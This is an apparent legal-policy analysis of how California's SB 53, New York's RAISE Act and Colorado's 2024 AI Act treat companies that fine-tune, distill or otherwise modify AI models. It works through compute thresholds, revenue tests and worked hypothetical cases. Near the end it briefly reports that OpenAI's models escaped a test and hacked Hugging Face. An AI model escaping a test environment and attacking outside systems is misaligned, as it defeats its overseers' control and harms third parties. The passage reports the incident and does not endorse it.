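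Some summaries describe this test incorrectly. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill also required a large developer to have trained a single frontier model that cost more than $5 million. The final 2025 print, which ends in "B", dropped that condition and applied the $5 million figure to distillation instead. Cooley's comparison still gives the earlier test. It also lists an annual audit and whistleblower protections as part of the original act, but neither is in the final print.

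The main argument for the clause was that training compute is a poor measure of what a distilled model can do. A company can spend heavily on a large model and then transfer much of its ability to a small one for a few million dollars. Without the clause, the company could keep the large model for internal use and sell only the small one. It would have to cover the large model in its safety framework, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the model the public used if that model's own training compute stayed below 10^26 operations. The clause would have put both models under the same rules.

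The $5 million floor also kept the clause from being too broad. Without it, a large developer might have needed a full safety protocol before releasing a small model distilled for a few hundred dollars.

The distillation clause would have been hard to apply, though. To tell whether it had distilled a frontier model, a company would have needed to know how much computing power went into the model whose answers it used, and developers of closed models often keep that secret. The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" was also vague, since a small model might match the larger one at programming and be far worse at chemistry. Training data can also contain text that other models wrote, sometimes without the developer's knowledge, and the act did not specify how much of it would count as distillation.

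The distillation clause would also have been fairly easy to avoid. It applied only to distillation from a model that met the main definition, so it didn't cover a model distilled from another distilled model. The cost test counted only the final training run, which probably left out the cost of generating the larger model's answers. A company that distilled a frontier model but had not spent $100 million on frontier models had no duties, however dangerous the result.

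The 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause along with the rest of the original article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the final version adopted California's approach to which models the law covers. The clause's removal seems to have been more a side effect of that bargain than a judgment about distillation. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it. She signed the amendment on 27 March, so the clause may have been in effect for about a week.

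Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the switch from a spending test to a revenue test, which could have changed the result in case 3. The software company's reinforcement learning cost about $104 million at the late-November price, just over the old $100 million limit. If the original training counted toward 10^26, the company might have been a large developer under the 2025 text. With $300 million in revenue, it cannot be a large frontier developer now.

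Under another deleted provision, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model to a buyer and kept none, the buyer became the large developer. An ordinary open-weight license would not have had that effect, because the original developer keeps its own rights. Under the amended act, a buyer that has trained nothing does not meet the definition of a frontier developer, even if it owns the model.

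Today, both states treat a distilled model like any other. The developer counts the operations in its own training run and, if it started from existing weights, the operations used to train those weights. Companies often start from existing weights. DeepSeek, for example, made the small versions of R1 by fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models on R1's answers. For such a model, the total includes the training of the model that supplied the weights but not the training of the model that supplied the answers, because distillation leaves the latter unchanged and so is not a modification "applied" to it. In New York, the legislature's removal of the distillation clause makes any other interpretation very difficult.

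### The verdicts

The table shows who would be a frontier developer on each reading. The answers are the same in both states.

| Case | The modifier must use more than 10^26 itself | The total counts against whoever takes the model past 10^26 | Every modifier inherits the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer | No | No | Possibly, if the provider's model is above 10^26 |
| 2. Consultancy | No | No | Yes |
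| 3. Software company | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Start-up | No | No | No |

The consultancy in case 2 is very probably not a frontier developer. If a court held that it was, the consultancy would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would owe a transparency report only if its version was new or substantially modified. It would face no civil penalty if its revenue was ordinary for a small firm. The classification matters much more for a consultancy that belongs to a group with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a firm should get legal advice before it sells a fine-tuned frontier model, and should record its own computing power and the reasons for its classification.

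Case 3 is close. The statutory text favors the software company, because it has used only 5×10^25 operations. But a regulator could make a strong practical argument that somebody must be responsible for a model trained with 1.3×10^26 operations in total, and only the software company trained it past the threshold. The company could also dispute the total by excluding the operations used to generate text during reinforcement learning, though that is the weaker reading of the counting rule. The company isn't a large frontier developer on any reading, so the prudent course takes little work. It can publish a model card with the basic information, set up a way to report incidents within New York's 72 hours, and give the relevant employees the notice of their rights that California requires. The card need not cite either statute, so the company can publish it without conceding that it is a frontier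 developer.

The start-up in case 4 is not a frontier developer, because its training took about 4×10^24 operations and it copied no weights. If it had instead trained a downloaded model on the same answers, and that model had already taken more than 10^26 operations to train, the start-up would be a frontier developer on the widest reading, like the consultancy.

The employer in case 1 used at most 4×10^20 operations, and the provider carried out the training. Someone could argue that the employer "initiated the training of" a frontier model by ordering the work only if the operations used to train the original model count toward a modifier's total. Even then, the employer would not owe a transparency report, because it uses the model for its own hiring and doesn't make it available to anyone else.

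## What compute thresholds catch and miss among modified models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models are at the frontier. This threshold identifies the largest AI companies reasonably well, but by late 2026 some of the most capable models and nearly all modified models fell below it. SB 1047 set a lower threshold of 3×10^25 operations for treating a modifier as a developer, which would have been little better at catching modified models.

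### Frontier models below 10^26

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. SB 53 also counts those operations, so the figure can be fairly compared with its threshold.

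Anthropic seems to have expected larger training runs. In a March 2025 statement posted by Willison (2025), it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26-operation model but that future models would be much bigger. Its models became far more capable, but most of the 2026 releases still took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

SB 53 requires transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so a company doesn't have to produce either for a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, however capable the model is. Anthropic can still be a large frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, and it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. It also voluntarily publishes long safety reports. But Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and the state cannot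 require that evidence for a model below the threshold.

Even on the widest reading of SB 53, inheriting 9×10^25 operations from an original model does not make a company a frontier developer. If a company published the weights of such a model, another firm could remove the safeguards and sell the result with no duties under either state's frontier law.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. One commenter on backslashN's post had guessed the Claude Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them took fewer than 10^26. He still expects Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models took more. A modifier who relied on his earlier guess would have wrongly placed those Opus 4 models above the threshold. This is mostly the provider's problem for closed models, but outside estimates of open-weight models can be wrong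 in the same way.

### A fixed number and a moving frontier

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, a level of ability that required 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would require 1.7×10^25 a year later and 2.8×10^24 a year after that. At the late-November price of computing power, the cost would fall from $207 million to $34 million and then to less than $6 million. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities, but even at threefold a year the threshold would soon be out of date.

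Compute thresholds can also catch too many models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing and continued investment could take more models past 10^26, including models from developers the legislature did not have in mind. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. The forecast depended on public compute estimates, so Kaplan's disclosure suggests a number toward the lower end. There is no authoritative public count of the models above 10^26 today.

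Both errors can affect the same modifier. Suppose the original developer in case 2 trained its model with 3×10^26 operations two years ago. At the sixfold rate, a developer could now match that model with about 8×10^24 operations. The consultancy's modified version of the old model would count as a frontier model, but an equally capable modified version of the new model would not.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, under which a law would cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected this to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold suits a law about the newest risks, but as the largest runs grew, the law would stop covering older models, even if those models could still help someone build a weapon. Modifiers usually start from older models, so they would be among the first the law would stop covering.

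The open-weight models that modifiers can download are some months behind the best closed ones. At Ho and colleagues' rate, matching a closed model six months after its release takes about 40% of the original compute. If the closed model used just under 10^26 operations, an open-weight equivalent might need 4×10^25. Few open-weight models, if any, are known to have used more than 10^26, so the consultancy's starting model in case 2 is unusually large.

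### Where real modified models fall

Three products show how much the size of a modification can vary.

The coding company Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. After users noticed signs of the model's origin, Cursor acknowledged that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Lee Robinson of Cursor said about a quarter of the final model's compute went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Kimi K2.5 has about 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens in two stages. That comes to about 6×10^24 operations, so Cursor's share would be about 1.8×10^25.

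In 2025, Nous Research built Hermes 4 405B by training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on a data set of about 19 billion tokens. The same year, Perplexity trained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts to make R1 1776, which answers questions about Chinese politics that the original refused or deflected.

| Modified model | Operations in the original | Operations in the modification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
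| Composer 2 | 6×10^24 | 1.8×10^25 | 2.4×10^25 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 5×10^22 per pass over the data | 3.8×10^25 |
| R1 1776 | 3×10^24 | 2×10^19 per pass, at 2,000 tokens per example | 3×10^24 |

These estimates are rough. Robinson may have been comparing chip time or cost instead of operations. If so, Cursor's real operation count could be lower, because reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than initial training.

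No plausible correction would bring any of the three models under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because even the largest compute total is well below 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would not have covered them either, because none started from a covered model. Even if Cursor had started from one, its 1.8×10^25 operations would have fallen short of the 3×10^25 threshold, although they would have cost about $37 million.

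Composer 2 is the nearest real counterpart to case 3. The modifier did most of the training, and a successor about four times as large would pass 10^26 operations in total. By contrast, Perplexity used almost no compute to make R1 1776, which was meant to remove a particular kind of refusal that many people outside China would be glad to lose. Removing refusals about biological weapons might take no more compute. None of these products is known to have caused serious harm, so their absence from the frontier laws isn't in itself a failure. But regulators can't use a compute threshold to tell a harmless small modification from a dangerous one.

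### The case for a threshold anyway

The strongest practical argument for a compute threshold is that a company already knows roughly how many operations training will take when it reserves the chips, months before it has a model to test. A law that must apply during training, such as SB 1047 with its required safety protocol, needs a trigger of this kind. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small firms without the law having to define them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue give the law a clear and narrow scope for now, but that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

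Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that passing the threshold should lead to closer scrutiny, in which regulators use other evidence to decide whether a model is dangerous. This answers the complaint that large models are often harmless, since the second test can release them. But a dangerous model below the threshold never gets the second test. A first filter can therefore work with many false alarms, but only if it misses very few dangerous models. Kaplan's disclosure is evidence that compute thresholds miss some dangerous original models, and they normally miss dangerous modified ones.

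The advantage of timing is also weaker for a modifier. The software company in case 3 can plan its own 5×10^25 operations precisely, but it also needs the original developer's figure if the law counts total compute. The threshold spares small firms as intended, but a small firm can do most of the things a legislature might worry about, including removing safeguards and publishing the resulting model.

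A lower threshold would help catch only heavy modifications. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal safety legislation. Sacks said that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the cutoff, and that the rule would burden smaller developers to the benefit of well-funded laboratories. Kaplan's figures from four days later put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 operations, and possibly below 10^25, so the proposed cutoff is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. His point about cost is stronger, because 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The proposed cutoff would probably cover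 Cursor's own training and the reinforcement learning in case 3, but the consultancy's $20,000 fine-tune would still be a thousand times too small.

### Other triggers, and what they do to a modifier

The table applies some alternatives to three of the invented cases, using illustrative cutoffs. The employer in case 1 would fall below every size-based cutoff.

| Trigger | 2. Consultancy | 3. Software company | 4. Start-up |
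|---|---|---|---|
| Own training compute above 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| Own compute cost above $10 million | No | Yes | No |
| Annual revenue above $500 million | No | No | No |
| More than one-third of the original's compute | No | Yes | No copied weights to compare |
| Dangerous abilities in tests | If the original has them | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |
| Company's AI research spending above $1 billion a year | No | No | No |

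A cost threshold works much like a compute threshold, but changing chip prices complicate it. Its one advantage for firms that modify models is that they can read their own spending off an invoice. It can also apply to distillation, as in New York's deleted clause, because it does not require a total of the operations inherited from earlier models.

Revenue measures a company's ability to afford compliance, and California's legislature used it that way. The California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 describes a $100 million revenue threshold as a way to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the legislature had raised it to $500 million. Revenue is easy for an outsider to check, at least for public companies, but it is almost unrelated to what a modifier did. A supermarket chain that tunes a model to answer questions about opening hours is above $500 million, while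 a five-person firm selling a model without safeguards is below it. Legislators can therefore use revenue to set how heavy the duties should be, but it is a poor test of who should have them.

A threshold based on tests of a model's abilities would come closest to measuring what legislators care about. It would cover a dangerous model even if the model cost almost nothing to make. But a modified model inherits the original's abilities, so testing only the finished model would cover everyone who modifies a dangerous open-weight model, including a consultancy that only taught it to draft contracts. Comparing test results before and after the change would avoid this, but the modifier would have to pay for the tests before knowing whether the law applied. A model may also perform worse in a test than it would for a determined attacker, so a firm could wrongly conclude in good faith that the law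 doesn't cover its model.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a measure that is easier to obtain, pretraining loss. This is the average error a model makes in predicting text after its initial training, and it tends to fall as models become more capable. Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports sharing the figures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. He also explains that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. Neither proposed using it to sort modifiers, and it would work badly for that, because the software company in case 3 could greatly improve a model with reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss.

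A threshold set as a share of the original model's compute tests whether the modifier has done enough to make the model its own. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than one-third of the original's training compute. Cursor used about three times the original's compute on Composer 2, which is far past such a limit, and it is hard to argue that Moonshot should answer for everything Composer 2 can do. The software company in case 3 would also pass the limit, since its reinforcement learning used 63% of the original's compute. This rule handles heavy modifications better than the 10^26 threshold does, because it works for models of any size. But the modifier again needs to know the original's training compute, and safeguards can be removed with far too little compute to reach the limit.

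Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead of the model. A law could apply to any firm that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, and cover its training, security and internal use of AI as well as its products. Such a law could cover Anthropic even though most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, because the duties would depend on the company's spending. Nobody would have to decide whether a large developer's latest release was a new model or a modified old one. Most modifiers would have no duties, though, and the proposal offers little protection against a small firm that does something reckless with a downloaded model.

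None of these triggers identifies both Cursor's kind of modification and the removal of safeguards with little compute. A law meant to cover both would need two tests. A threshold set as a share of the original model's compute, or at a fixed figure around 10^25 operations, could identify the firms that have in effect built their own model. For everyone else, a better test is whether the modifier knowingly weakened the safeguards, as Williams and colleagues proposed. Because this test depends on conduct, a regulator would often learn that a modifier had met it only after something had gone wrong. Colorado's law avoids the problem of scale by basing its requirements on how a model is used, but it is not aimed at catastrophes.

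### California's review of its definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department only recommends changes, and the legislature decides whether to make them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered, but the legislature removed that power, according to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the operation counts itself.

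The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's register of agency reports showed no filing in August 2026 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and the department does not appear to have published its recommendations by early December.

The California Department of Technology's web page *transparency in frontier ai act* reproduces the instructions for the review, which require the department to keep the term "frontier developer" aimed at developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A consultancy that spends $20,000 modifying someone else's model is not at the frontier. This supports the narrower reading of SB 53, in which a modifier must use more than 10^26 operations of its own to count as a frontier developer. The instructions are less decisive for case 3, because a company that spends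 about $104 million on reinforcement learning might be near the frontier in some fields.

The department must also prefer definitions that let people determine early and simply whether the law applies to them, and that outsiders can verify. Counting only a modifier's own operations makes the determination early and simple, because the modifier knows that number in advance. It is harder to verify, since outsiders have misjudged even Anthropic's training compute and usually know less about a private fine-tune. Revenue and published prices are easier to check but reveal less about the model. The department will have to trade some of these aims against each other.

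The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations, the department would probably recommend moving California's threshold toward it.

The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, so commenters could not have known about it. The department can still consider the new figures, because SB 53 requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments". If it does not, its next opportunity will be the following report, a year away.

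Even a prompt recommendation would take time to become law. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to make them urgent. A bill based on the first report would probably take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer would then need less than one-fiftieth of the compute it needed in September 2025 to reach the same level of ability.

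The legislature may also act on other advice first. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law had not covered the incident, and Senator Wiener called its narrower scope a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

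On 18 November the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations separate from the Department of Technology's review. As summarized in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for state-set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include the consultancy in case 2 and the start-up in case 4, which, on the better reading, have no duties under SB 53. A bill would have to specify whether a company that only modifies models is an AI company, and whether a $20,000 fine-tune needs an independent test.

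New York's threshold is also in its statute, so changing it would almost certainly take a new act. The state's AI oversight office probably could not replace 10^26 with another number by rulemaking. When Governor Hochul announced the office in December 2025, she said it would publish annual reports, which would be a natural place to recommend a change.

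## Colorado's 2024 law: a new risk of discrimination makes the developer

Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before it took effect, but the act's wording still matters because other bills use similar language and the 2026 law reworks the same idea. Under the 2024 act, a modifier's status depended on whether the change created a new risk of discrimination, whereas in California and New York it depends on computing power. A $50 fine-tune could therefore make a company a developer in Colorado, while a $100 million one might not.

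### What counted as a modification

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a developer as a person doing business in the state who develops an AI system or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one. It defined such a modification as a deliberate change that resulted in "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". The definition set no minimum size for the change, despite the word "substantially".

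A deliberate change would have met this part of the test even if the company making it did not intend to discriminate. For example, a company that fine-tuned a model to improve its hiring would have met it even if it did not know that its data was biased.

The act's definition of an AI system covered any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. That would normally include the instructions and scoring rules around a model as well as its weights, so a firm could have become a developer by rewriting a tool's standing instructions. Changing only how a tool was used was probably not enough. If a manager pasted résumés into an unmodified writing assistant and asked for a ranking, the system stayed the same, though the risk to applicants could be just as great.

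Deciding whether a risk was "new" would have meant comparing the system before and after the change. The definition did not settle whether making an existing bias worse counted as a new risk. If a model already favored younger applicants and fine-tuning doubled the effect, the company could have argued that the risk was not new. The attorney general could have replied that "any" is a broad word and that extra harm is a new risk. The attorney general's reading fits the act's purpose better, but a court might have accepted either one.

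"Reasonably foreseeable" set an objective standard based on what a careful person would have expected, so a modifier could not avoid developer status by failing to test.

Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavored people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It did not include using a system solely to test for discrimination or to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity. Creating other kinds of risk did not make a company a developer, so the consultancy in case 2 would not have become one in Colorado by training away its model's refusals to discuss weapons.

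Most of a developer's duties applied only to a "high-risk" system, meaning one that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A substantial factor included any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person that somebody used as a basis for the decision. The developer of any other system mainly had to make sure consumers knew they were dealing with AI, unless that was obvious.

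SB 1047 would have given a modifier the duties of a developer once it passed a threshold. Colorado's act had no threshold that transferred responsibility from one firm to the other, so the original developer and the modifier could both have been developers of the same system. The original developer's duty of care covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". That would have helped a company whose terms prohibited using its model for hiring, but not one that sold its model for hiring.

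### The exception for systems that keep learning

Some systems continue to adjust themselves after a business starts using them. A screening tool might, for example, update its rankings every month based on which applicants the managers hired. Without an exception, each update could have been a new modification. The act excluded a change to a high-risk system if it met four conditions:

1. The system continued to learn after a deployer received it or began using it.
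2. The change resulted from that learning.
3. The deployer, or a contractor working for it, had "predetermined" the change when completing its initial impact assessment.
4. The system's technical documentation included the change.

The word "and" joined the conditions, so a change had to meet all four. An ordinary fine-tune would usually have failed the first two, because someone retrains the system deliberately at a particular time. A company that retrained its tool every quarter could have argued that this was continued learning, but it would still have needed to plan for the retraining in its first assessment.

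The third condition is the hardest to interpret. A company can decide in advance that its tool will learn from managers' choices, but it cannot know how those choices will change the tool. If "predetermined" required the company to know the resulting change, almost no learning system would have qualified. It more likely required the company to plan the process, including the data and any limits on what could change. On that reading, an update could introduce a new bias without counting as a modification, although the deployer would still have owed reasonable care.

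Only the deployer or its contractor could plan the change. A vendor that sold the same learning system to many businesses would have depended on what each customer wrote in its assessment, rather than on the vendor's own planning.

### What a developer owed

A deployer of a high-risk system already had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, run a risk-management program, complete impact assessments and publish a statement about the systems it used. It also had to notify people before a decision about them and, if the decision went against them, give reasons and a chance to correct their data and appeal. A deployer that also became a developer took on the duties in the table, but many of them did not apply if it kept the modified system for itself.

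| Developer's duty | System supplied to others | System kept in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination | Yes | Yes, though a deployer owed this already |
| Documentation of uses, training data, limitations, bias testing and human monitoring | Yes | No |
| Public statement on the types of high-risk systems supplied and how the developer manages their risks | Yes, with an update within 90 days of a modification | No systems to list |
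| Notice of discrimination risks to the attorney general and to known deployers and other developers | Yes, within 90 days | Yes, within 90 days |

A developer that complied with these requirements, and with any rules the attorney general made, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

The act expressly excused a developer that was also the deployer from preparing the documentation, unless it provided the system to an unaffiliated deployer. The public statement had to cover only systems that the developer "currently makes available to a deployer or other developer", so the act indirectly excused a company that supplied its system to nobody else, which had no systems to describe.

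For a company that kept its system in-house, the main added duty was notifying the attorney general. A deployer had to report within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. A developer's 90 days started earlier, when its testing showed that the system was "reasonably likely" to have caused it. The developer also had to warn any other known developers of the system, possibly including the firm that trained the original model.

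The original developer of a high-risk system had to give its documentation to deployers and to the system's other developers, including any modifier that had become one. But the original developer could withhold trade secrets, so a modifier might not have learned much about the original training data.

Only the attorney general could have enforced the act. A company would have had a defense if it had found and fixed its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and had also followed a recognized risk-management framework.

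### Impact assessments and small companies

A deployer had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, repeat it at least once a year, and complete another within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. This last duty applied no matter who made the modification, so if a vendor sent its customers a substantially modified version, each customer would have needed a new assessment.

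The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. It also had to describe any risks of discrimination and what the deployer had done about them. If the deployer had used data to customize the system, the assessment had to give an overview of the categories of that data. An assessment done after a modification also had to explain how closely the system's actual use had matched the developer's intended uses. The deployer had to keep these records for at least three years after it stopped using the system.

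Section 6-1-1703(6) excused some small deployers from the risk-management program, the impact assessments and the public statement. They still owed reasonable care, the notices and explanations to consumers, and notice to the attorney general. To qualify, a deployer had to meet every condition for as long as it used the system:

- It had fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees.
- It did not use its own data to train the system.
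- It used the system only for the intended uses that the developer had disclosed.
- The system's continued learning relied on data from other sources.
- It gave consumers any impact assessment that the developer had provided, if the information was substantially similar to what the deployer's own would have contained.

Taken literally, the fourth condition excluded systems that did not keep learning. The drafters probably meant that any continued learning had to use other people's data.

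A small company lost the exemption if it trained the system on its own data, whether or not the training created a new risk of discrimination. A ten-person firm that tuned a tool on perfectly balanced records might not have become a developer, but it would have needed a risk-management program and annual assessments. The rule existed because a vendor's impact assessment describes the system the vendor tested, and may no longer be accurate once a customer has trained the system on its own records. The rule was still blunt, because it applied regardless of how much data the firm used or what effect the data had.

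The exemption also fit poorly with the exception for learning systems, which applied only if the deployer had planned the change in an impact assessment. Exempt deployers did not have to complete one, so a small company could have used the exception only by completing an assessment voluntarily.

### The employer in case 1

In case 1, a company with 45 employees ranks job applicants using a closed model that a provider has tuned on the company's hiring records.

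The system is high-risk because the company uses an AI-generated ranking as a basis for employment decisions, even though a manager has the final say. The act exempted chat programs that answer questions under a suitable use policy, but not when the program was a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

Fine-tuning is a deliberate change, and the employer chose the data and the purpose. The provider could also be said to have modified the system, since its computers did the training. The act did not require a court to pick only one of them. Because the employer supplied the records and ordered the training, its best argument, that it had merely bought a service, would have been weak.

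Hiring records reflect the decisions of the people who did the hiring. If the company has rarely hired women for technical jobs, a model trained on its records may learn to rank women lower, even if the records omit applicants' sex, because other details can reveal it. The original model may have had its own biases, but it had not learned from this company's records. Because the added risk is both new and easy to foresee, the employer would very probably have been a developer.

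The exception for learning systems would not have helped, because this was a single round of training before the company began using the tool.

As a developer, the employer would have had almost no extra duties. It would have had to notify the attorney general of probable discrimination as well as confirmed cases. It would not have needed to prepare a developer's documentation or public statement, because it did not supply the system to anyone. Losing the small-deployer exemption would have added far more duties, as the table shows.

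| Duty | Standard hiring tool, no tuning | Tool tuned on the employer's records | Tuned tool also licensed to another employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | As a deployer | As a deployer and a developer | As a deployer and a developer |
| Notices, reasons and appeals for applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-management program, impact assessments and a deployer's public statement | No, if it met the other conditions | Yes | Yes |
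| Developer's documentation and public statement | No | No | Yes |
| Notice to the attorney general | Confirmed discrimination | Probable discrimination as well | Probable discrimination as well |

If the company had instead written instructions for an untuned tool, it might have kept the exemption, because instructions do not train a model. It could still have become a developer if the instructions created a new risk of discrimination, for example by telling the tool to prefer applicants from certain neighborhoods.

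The provider would have had more obligations, because it supplied the tuned system to an unaffiliated deployer and so could not have used the relief for in-house systems. If it sold the service for hiring, it would probably have owed the employer documentation, including what it knew about the risk of tuning on past hiring decisions.

The act's treatment of the other three cases would have depended on how customers used the models. The consultancy in case 2 and the software company in case 3 would have been developers if their changes created a new risk of discrimination, but they would have had substantial duties only if the result was a high-risk system. The start-up in case 4 would have been a developer regardless of the modification test because it trained its own model.

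### Attempts to change the test

During the bill's passage, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) included a separate test for changes to general-purpose models. A deliberate change met this test if it created a new risk of discrimination, materially changed the model's purpose, or affected its "compliance". The amendment also required developers of general-purpose models to tell businesses that built on those models about their capabilities and limitations. It exempted many open-source models from its documentation rules if the developer published the weights.

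This clause would have covered a modifier that turned a general assistant into a hiring tool, even if nobody could point to a new risk of discrimination. But it was poorly drafted. The amendment defined a general-purpose "model", then referred to the purpose and compliance of an undefined general-purpose "system", and left unclear what that system had to comply with. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), by the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, dropped the clause and kept only the test of a new discrimination risk.

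About a month after the act passed, the tech industry's objections led Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser to ask for revisions, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The legislature had set up a task force to study possible changes, and industry groups sent it detailed proposals.

The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce suggested defining a modification as a change that "materially increases the known risk" of discrimination in their December 2024 draft, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*. They considered "reasonably foreseeable" too vague. They also wanted to limit impact assessments to one a year, even after a modification.

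Their wording would have settled the question about existing biases, because a change that doubled a known bias would have counted. Otherwise it was much more favorable to modifiers. A company would have benefited from not testing its tuned model, because it might then not have known of any risk. The employer in case 1 could have said truthfully that it did not know its hiring records were biased.

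Another proposal, in an unattributed marked-up copy of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, would have made more extensive changes. A company would modify a system that was not yet high-risk by intentionally giving it a purpose that made it high-risk, "whether through development or deployment". If the system was already high-risk, only a change to its "core capabilities" that "materially increases" the foreseeable risk of discrimination would count as a modification.

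The part about purpose closed a gap, because a business that set up a general assistant to make lending decisions would have modified the system even if it left the weights unchanged. But the proposal did not define core capabilities, which created a new gap. If a company bought a tool that ranked applicants and tuned it on biased records, the tool's rankings would be less fair, but its capability, ranking applicants, would arguably be the same.

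The proposal would also have limited a modifier's responsibility to actions related to the risk it had introduced and to information in its own "possession, custody, or control". This sensibly addresses a problem with the act, since a modifier often cannot find out how the original developer trained a model, and it seems unfair to hold it responsible for biases it did not add. But some discrimination results from the two firms' work combined. For example, the original model may associate certain hobbies with men, and the modifier's records may favor applicants with those hobbies. Each firm could then blame the other, and a rejected applicant would have no way to tell which was right.

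The same proposal would also have defined developers as only those who make a system publicly available, so the employer in case 1 would not have been a developer. It would have limited high-risk systems to those designed or modified to make a consequential decision, which might have excluded a tool that only ranked applicants for a manager. If the tool was still high-risk, though, the employer would still have lost the small-deployer exemption, because the proposal left that clause unchanged.

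Consumer advocates were also dissatisfied with the act, and some wanted stricter rules, The Colorado Sun reported. Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025) describes a hearing on 20 December 2024 at which industry groups asked for easier compliance and several consumer privacy advocates sought changes of their own. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Reports both presented. The two sides disagreed strongly on how far developers and deployers should be responsible for preventing discrimination. For applicants, the argument for the broad test is that a new risk can do harm whether or not the modifier knew about it, and that the modifier is much better able to test for it than they are.

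The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) suggested that changes to the definition of a modification might become "irrelevant" if the two sides could agree on fixed intervals for impact assessments. Fixed intervals would have settled when a deployer had to repeat its assessment, but not who was a developer, which also depended on the definition. The task force found firm disagreement over the duty of care and the small-business exemption, and made no substantive recommendation on either. Attempts to amend the act in 2025 failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

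### Bills with similar wording

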